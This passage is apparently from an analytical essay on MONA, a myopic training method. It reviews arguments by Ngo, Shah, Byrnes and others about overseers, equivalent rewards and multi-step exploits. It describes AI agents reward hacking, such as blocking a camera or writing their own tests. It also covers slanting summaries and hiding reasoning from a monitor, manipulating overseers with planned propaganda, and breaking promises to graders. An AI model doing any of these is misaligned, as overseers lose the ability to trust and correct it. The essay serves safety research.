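Højmark and colleagues mainly studied coding and did not compare short and long horizons, so their results do not show whether MONA makes reward-seeking more or less likely. But they suggest that the content of the reward matters more as a model becomes more reward-seeking. When the late version believed that the grader valued honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version. Such a model would have a reason to break the promise if it knew that its reward came from a predictor of task completion, and a reason to keep it if the reward came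 from an overseer who valued honesty.

That good behaviour would depend on what the model believes about the overseer. If the model concluded that the overseer could not check a claim, it might stop being honest about that claim. Hindsight does not remove this problem, because a reward-seeking model would then aim for whatever looks good afterwards.

Such a model might also undermine the short horizon. If it had come to value approval for its own sake, it could act now to win more approval later, even though training had never rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that an agent with goals of its own might choose a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Myopic optimization gives the agent no incentive to develop such goals, but training would not reliably remove them if each step kept earning approval.

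## Whether an overseer good enough to train a capable agent rewards the same plans

To produce a useful agent without multi-step exploits, myopic optimization needs an overseer who rewards the early steps of good plans but not those of exploits. In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that any overseer could do this for a very capable agent. He thinks an overseer who can foresee where such an agent's actions lead will reward much the same plans as ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues credit Ngo's essay, among other discussions, for one of the limitations they list.

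### The handicap of judging in advance

Ngo argues that in ordinary RL, the people who set the reward only have to recognize a good outcome, and training identifies which actions led to it. Under myopic optimization, the overseer has to understand in advance every method the agent is supposed to learn. He concludes that the overseer must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more. AlphaGo's designers needed only a rule for identifying a win. Ngo estimates that the program would have arrived years or decades later if they had needed to understand the advantages of each of its moves.

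He gives a smaller example in the discussion below the essay. An agent sends an email, and nobody can tell yet whether this was a good idea. With ordinary RL, the designers can give the email zero reward and reward the agent when a useful reply arrives. Training then credits the email for the reply. An overseer under MONA has to decide how to reward the email before any reply comes.

Ngo concedes that for plans that take years or decades, someone has to forecast the results under either method, because the actual results would arrive too late to train on. He would also think better of myopic optimization if crediting early actions for distant rewards turned out to be a serious bottleneck for ordinary RL. Spotify has had difficulty tracing two months of listening to a single recommendation, which suggests that it sometimes is.

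Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, builds on the first of these points in his reply. If somebody has to make the forecast, he does not want it to be the agent, because nobody can yet trust the agent to choose actions for the right reasons. Neither of them discusses another option here, which is to use an outcome-trained predictor. This removes much of the handicap, because the predictor can learn from records that an action works without anyone understanding why.

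### Semi-myopia

Ngo also describes a compromise he calls semi-myopia. The overseer watches the whole episode and then scores each action separately, knowing what it led to. Training still credits each action only with its own score, so the algorithm is as short-sighted as before. In the email example, the overseer could read the reply before scoring the email.

Shah had suggested this as an answer to the handicap, but Ngo pointed out that it gives up the protection. If a series of actions manipulates the overseer into thinking that the final state is wonderful, the overseer will approve of every action in hindsight, and training will strengthen them all, just as ordinary RL would. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation lasting a given number of actions should judge before watching that many. Five years later, the MONA paper ruled out any score based on an action's observed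 effects.

Semi-myopia is sometimes better than ordinary RL on the measured reward. An overseer who watches a recording of Camera Dropbox and sees the agent block the camera can lower the reward for every step of the exploit. But this protects only against exploits that the overseer recognizes afterwards, and MONA is meant to prevent exploits that nobody recognizes.

### Every approval function matches some reward

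Ngo's next argument is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be the score on which a short-sighted agent trains. Whatever the scores are, there is a reward for which ordinary RL, if it works perfectly, arrives at the same behaviour:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The formula comes from the equation that defines the value $Q^*$ of an action followed by the best possible play:

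$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

If we substitute $M$ for $Q^*$ and Ngo's reward for $R$, the γ terms cancel and both sides equal $M(s,a)$. So $M$ is the optimal value function of that reward.

The can-collecting robot shows what such a reward looks like. With the overseer's approval included, the best action scores 1.33 when the battery is low (recharging) and 2.67 when it is high (searching). With a discount factor of 0.9, the conversion gives:

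| Action with a low battery | Score under myopic optimization | Average equivalent reward under ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.17 | 0.17 − 0.9 × 2.00 = −1.63 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.9 × 1.33 = −0.70 |
| Recharge | 1.33 | 1.33 − 0.9 × 2.67 = −1.07 |

The equivalent reward is lower for recharging than for waiting. Ordinary RL still learns to recharge, because it accounts for the higher value of a full battery at the next step.

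Ngo concludes that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted thinker. If the scores reflect long-term value, an agent has to work out long-term consequences to find the actions with high scores, however developers train it. Shah agrees, and this seems right. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes how the effect might extend to the agent's desires. An agent can predict its overseer's verdict better if it has its own expectations about the future, because the overseer is thinking about the same future. Training might therefore strengthen desires about later events as long as those desires help the agent get approval for its next step.

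It is less clear that the equivalence matters for safety. Alex Turner, who studies why AI agents might seek power, objected that scores drawn at random also have an equivalent reward, but nobody expects an agent that follows random scores to pursue power. He also noted that the conversion generally needs a reward that depends on the action as well as the outcome. Designers who reward only outcomes, such as with a point per can, would not produce the last column of the table.

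### Whether the two rewards carry the same errors

Shah defends myopic optimization mainly by arguing that a small error in a reward can create an incentive for something catastrophic, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. Ngo's formula helps show when this is true.

Suppose the overseer overrates a bad action in one state, raising the best score available there by δ. A short-sighted agent in that state takes the bad action, but the error gives it no reason to go there. In the equivalent reward, the bad action earns more, but every move into that state earns γδ less, which exactly cancels the added incentive to go there.

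A mistake in a directly written reward comes with no such penalty. If one action earns $e$ too much, ordinary RL passes the error back to earlier steps, so it is worth $\gamma^k e$ to an agent $k$ steps away. The agent then has an incentive to travel to the faulty state, and to return if it can collect the reward again. So equivalent rewards exist for both kinds of training, but an isolated error has different effects in approval than in reward.

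Ngo answers that errors in approval may not be isolated, because a small mistake in how the overseer arrives at the scores can change many of them. He imagines an overseer who approves of actions insofar as they lead to more berries. Gaining power helps an agent collect berries, so this overseer approves of steps towards power, just as a reward of one point per berry would encourage them. In the extreme case, the overseer perfectly forecasts how many points the best possible play would earn after each action. Then $M$ is the optimal value function for the points, and Ngo's formula gives back the original reward, including all its faults.

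Mathematical equivalence therefore does not show that approval and reward have the same errors. They do when the approval is a forecast of the faulty outcome. A predictor trained on measured outcomes comes close to this, because one fault in the measure raises the score of every recorded step that led to the fault. An overseer who judges the intended outcome is more likely to make only local mistakes.

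Shah replied to the berry example that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that a person giving rewards could also disapprove if they noticed. He is right about exploits that people notice, but his answer doesn't cover unnoticed ones. An agent rewarded for berries is rewarded automatically when an unnoticed exploit gets it more berries, while an overseer needs some reason to approve of the exploit's early steps.

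Shah's own example has a similar weakness. A program had learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going in circles, and he argued that a human overseer would not have approved. He conceded that a human giving the rewards by hand would probably have prevented the circling too. The example therefore supports using human judgement but doesn't show that the training has to be short-sighted.

Ngo accepts that his equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its own training. An agent under ordinary RL would seek out the steps at which it can raise its reward, which a short-sighted agent would not do systematically. But he considers this unimportant because random exploration is very unlikely to lead an agent to a way of altering its training code. He thinks an agent that does alter the code must already have wanted to, and that the priority is to prevent that intention from arising.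 This is plausible for well-protected code, but the MONA experiments show that exploration finds easier targets, such as a camera the agent can block or tests it writes for itself.

### The novel and the rocket

The most important part of Ngo's essay is about manipulation. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. No single paragraph can manipulate anyone, but the agent plans a series of paragraphs that make a good novel and together contain a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. In doing so, it reads the propaganda, is influenced by it and gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score. Training then strengthens the agent's habit of planning to manipulate the overseer.

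The overseer might try to predict only that propaganda will appear, without imagining the text. Ngo replies that the propaganda may be part of what makes the book sell, so the overseer has to analyse it closely enough to know its effect on readers.

Ngo argues that if the overseer's predictions are too rough to reproduce the propaganda, they are also too rough to train a capable agent. Suppose the agent is building a rocket in a simulation and makes particular nuts and bolts months before it needs them. The overseer can reward this only by foreseeing which nuts and bolts the rocket will require. Ngo considers it possible but unlikely that predictions would be good enough for the bolts and too rough for the propaganda, because engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does.

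The rocket is the weaker of the two examples. An overseer doesn't have to foresee every bolt if the agent has already drawn the rocket, because the drawings are part of the state. The overseer can judge the drawings as engineering when the agent makes them, then later check that the bolts match. Neither judgement involves imagining a persuasive text. Long projects often produce plans, drawings and notes that make the next step easier to judge. A novel is harder to judge step by step, because the value of its first paragraph depends on pages that don't exist yet, although an outline would help.

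The example of the novel also depends on what the overseer forecasts. If the goal is sales, propaganda that sells books counts in the plan's favour. If the overseer judges what the designers want, it has reason to mark the paragraph down as soon as it expects the book to contain propaganda, even without imagining the text. This works only if the overseer can foresee the propaganda and recognize it as propaganda.

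Ngo's argument is strongest when the overseer looks ahead by running the agent forward. He mentions that an overseer might start a second copy of the simulation to see how the actions play out, though he admits this stretches the meaning of myopia. In the loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker, the agent learned to slant its summaries when a roll-out supplied the approval, which supports his argument. None of the MONA experiments tested whether the agent's future output can sway an overseer who thinks about that output without running the agent.

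### Imitation and separate judgements

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that one kind of short-sighted training avoids the problem. In this training, the overseer produces their own answer, and the agent's answer is moved closer to it. The overseer never judges what the agent's output would achieve, so the agent gains nothing by being persuasive. The overseer would have help from AI systems so that the agent could become more capable than a person. Ngo added a note to his essay calling this a reasonable point, but he did not expect imitation to compete with other methods.

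Imitation is also only as safe as what the agent imitates, since a copy would reproduce the original's exploits. Another participant observed that short-sighted training to copy an agent trained with ordinary RL hardly differs from ordinary RL.

Shah also relies on giving the overseer help, but keeps the overseer's approval as the reward. In debate, for example, a judge and one model together oversee the other model. This combined overseer is slow but more capable than either model, so the trained agent can surpass humans without surpassing its overseer. Shah conceded that if an agent became more capable than its overseer, short-sighted training might be no better than ordinary RL at producing the right behaviour.

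Shah and Ngo traced much of their disagreement to how people judge actions. Ngo thinks that people mostly consider outcomes, so an overseer of novel strategies will end up predicting and evaluating consequences. Shah thinks that people mostly follow habits and rules. He notes that most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, probably without first working out the results. Such rules could stop an overseer from approving a harmful step that leads to a good score. They help less in choosing among unfamiliar but permissible actions, such as moves in Go, which is the harder part of training a capable agent.

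In a different defence, Turner argued that a short-sighted agent can carry out a dangerous plan only if many more or less independent approvals combine to produce it. Suppose that a plan has ten steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly preferring each. The chance that the overseer prefers all ten is one in ten billion if the mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they all have the same cause.

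Ngo argued that the approvals aren't independent, because the overseer judges every action by whether it will lead to the goal. This objection limits Turner's argument but doesn't refute it. An overseer whose mistakes have unrelated causes, such as a misleading explanation at one step and carelessness at another, will seldom approve every step of an exploit. An overseer with a systematic blind spot might approve them all, and so might a predictor fitted to records in which the exploit succeeded.

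### What the optimality theorems promise

Farquhar and colleagues give two theoretical results on how capable a MONA agent can be. Theorem C.3 concerns ideal approval, which equals the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from the next state onwards. Without discounting, the agent then chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\, v_{\pi^*}(s') \,\right] \right) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

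where $v_{\pi^*}$ is the value of a state under that best policy. This is how an optimal agent chooses, so short-sighted training does not in itself limit what an agent can achieve.

"Optimal" here refers to the environment's reward. In Camera Dropbox, ideal approval based on the points would be 1.88 for the detour and 0.96 for the direct route, so the agent would learn the exploit. The theorem converts a reward into an approval function, the reverse of Ngo's conversion, so the approval function inherits the reward's faults. The exact approval in the experiments avoided this because it came from the designers' own rule.

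Theorem C.4 is the result, mentioned earlier, that approval based on an expert's value function produces an agent at least as good as the expert. In every state the agent picks the action with the highest value if the expert plays on afterwards, so

$$Q_\pi(s, \pi_{\text{MONA}}(s)) \geq Q_\pi(s, \pi(s)) = V_\pi(s)$$

where π is the expert's policy. Replacing the expert's first action with the agent's therefore never lowers the expected total. The same holds at the next state and the one after, so replacing all the expert's actions doesn't lower it either. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as zero steps of improvement on the expert and MONA as one.

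One round of training can improve only slightly on the expert. Suppose the expert for the can-collecting robot always waits, which brings in 50 cans over 100 steps. A robot trained on this expert's value function starts with a full battery, searches until the charge is low, and then waits. It searches first because searching collects more cans immediately and the expert would not use the remaining charge. It collects 53 cans on average, while a robot that searches and recharges collects about 134. Developers could use the trained robot as the next expert and repeat the process, but this is policy iteration, which can eventually find the exploits in the measured reward as well as the good plans.

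### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because the move's foresight surprised even experts. Theorem C.3 is consistent with this view, since ideal approval would have rewarded the move, but no human could have given that approval.

A predictor trained on the results of enough recorded games might have given the move a high score, because it can link similar positions to wins without an explanation of why they led to wins. In Go this would be a clear advantage. But if the measure of success is faulty, such a predictor could also reward an agent for blocking a camera, even when nobody can see the point of doing so. Designers have to decide whether the benefits they expect from surprising plans outweigh the harms, and this depends mainly on how well they can measure success.

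A MONA agent can still do things no person could. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may work at a speed and scale that make new strategies possible, even if an overseer can follow each step.

### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes expects the loss to be far greater than a few brilliant moves. His essay discusses an idea he got from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Shah confirmed in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post that it is the same idea as MONA. Byrnes grants that the idea solves the problem it addresses, in which an agent gains a little from a harmful act, nobody notices, and training strengthens the behaviour until the agent escapes control. But he suspects that an agent trained with MONA could not accomplish anything significant.

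He asks the reader to imagine writing an email while believing that the world will end when they press Send and that their boss will then judge the email. Even a lazy employee cares a little about what happens next week, but the agent cares about the email's results only to the extent that the boss foresees them.

Byrnes's first objection is that the overseer lacks context. An agent designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what tempering temperature the factory uses for its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the overseer would need to know the design and a good deal of metallurgy to judge it. Because the agent doesn't care about the aeroplane, the overseer has to score the one useful proposal above perhaps a thousand or a million that look similar, which takes more than confirming that the question is sensible. Byrnes fears that this would amount to redoing much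 of the project.

The objection is partly about how much the overseer would have to read. MONA lets the overseer read everything that happened earlier in the episode. If an overseer did so before judging each step of a 100-step project, it would read about 5,000 steps in total. Byrnes's version audits only a small fraction of steps, and auditing one in 50 would reduce the total to roughly one reading of the project. A language model overseer could read even more. But reading a record doesn't always provide the understanding that comes from doing the work, and the overseer still has to understand the subject.

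Byrnes also doubts that the agent would learn to gather information well. In his example, an agent working on laser sensors says it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The overseer cannot tell whether the agent is really unsure or already knows the answer and has learned that such requests win approval. An overseer can only reward requests that look helpful. This limitation seems real, but it often does little harm. In this case, the worst result is an unnecessary purchase. A predictor fitted to many similar projects would have an advantage, since it could learn which requests tended to improve the result even if it didn't know what the agent was unsure about.

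Neither Theorem C.4 nor the MONA experiments settle the dispute. The theorem assumes that the overseer has the knowledge Byrnes thinks an outsider to the project would lack, and the experiments used short tasks with little context for the overseer to miss.

Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, through a form of reinforcement learning that involves planning, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also allows that MONA might not reduce capability, and might even increase it, in the systems of the time, which were not very good at working things out for themselves. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he still rules out MONA, mainly because he thinks it would make AI less capable.

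### When to use MONA

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of that time, arguing that the risks were limited and that developers could usually notice an exploit and change the reward. They recommended more monitoring first. In the comments on the blog post, Shah wrote that there was not much serious reward hacking at all, let alone the multi-step kind.

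According to the paper, this patching works only if developers notice the bad behaviour, can correct it without ruining the agent, and can switch the agent off and replace it, all before it does serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues expected these conditions to fail as systems became more capable, especially once models could copy themselves.

They also made an exception for cases where developers cannot tolerate even rare, disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Based on the loan experiment, they firmly recommended, even for existing models, that developers who include a monitor's verdict in the reward not use ordinary RL over the whole episode unless they can accept that the model may hide its reasoning.

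The claim that exploits are mild has become less plausible. In 2025 Byrnes described the lies told by OpenAI's o3 as obvious and easy to train away. In 2026 Højmark and colleagues reported reward-seeking that grew during a training run of o3 without safety training. This behavior is harder to notice, so developers may see nothing to patch.

This weakens the argument for waiting but doesn't by itself justify MONA. A model that breaks a promise to complete a coding task may be rewarded in the same step, and a short horizon would not prevent that. More monitoring, the paper's first recommendation, is also less reassuring if the model is learning what its grader checks.

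The case for MONA depends more on how long a period the rewards cover. In the comments on Byrnes's 2025 essay, Shah argued that ordinary RL encourages hidden power-seeking only if the power-seeking pays off within that period, which was then quite short. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten, because the most valuable tasks need long memory. The 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for language models already describes episodes of more than 100 turns. These leave far more room for multi-step exploits than the two steps in which the loan model learned its code. Developers who train on such episodes with a monitor's verdict in the reward already meet the conditions under which the paper advised against ordinary RL.
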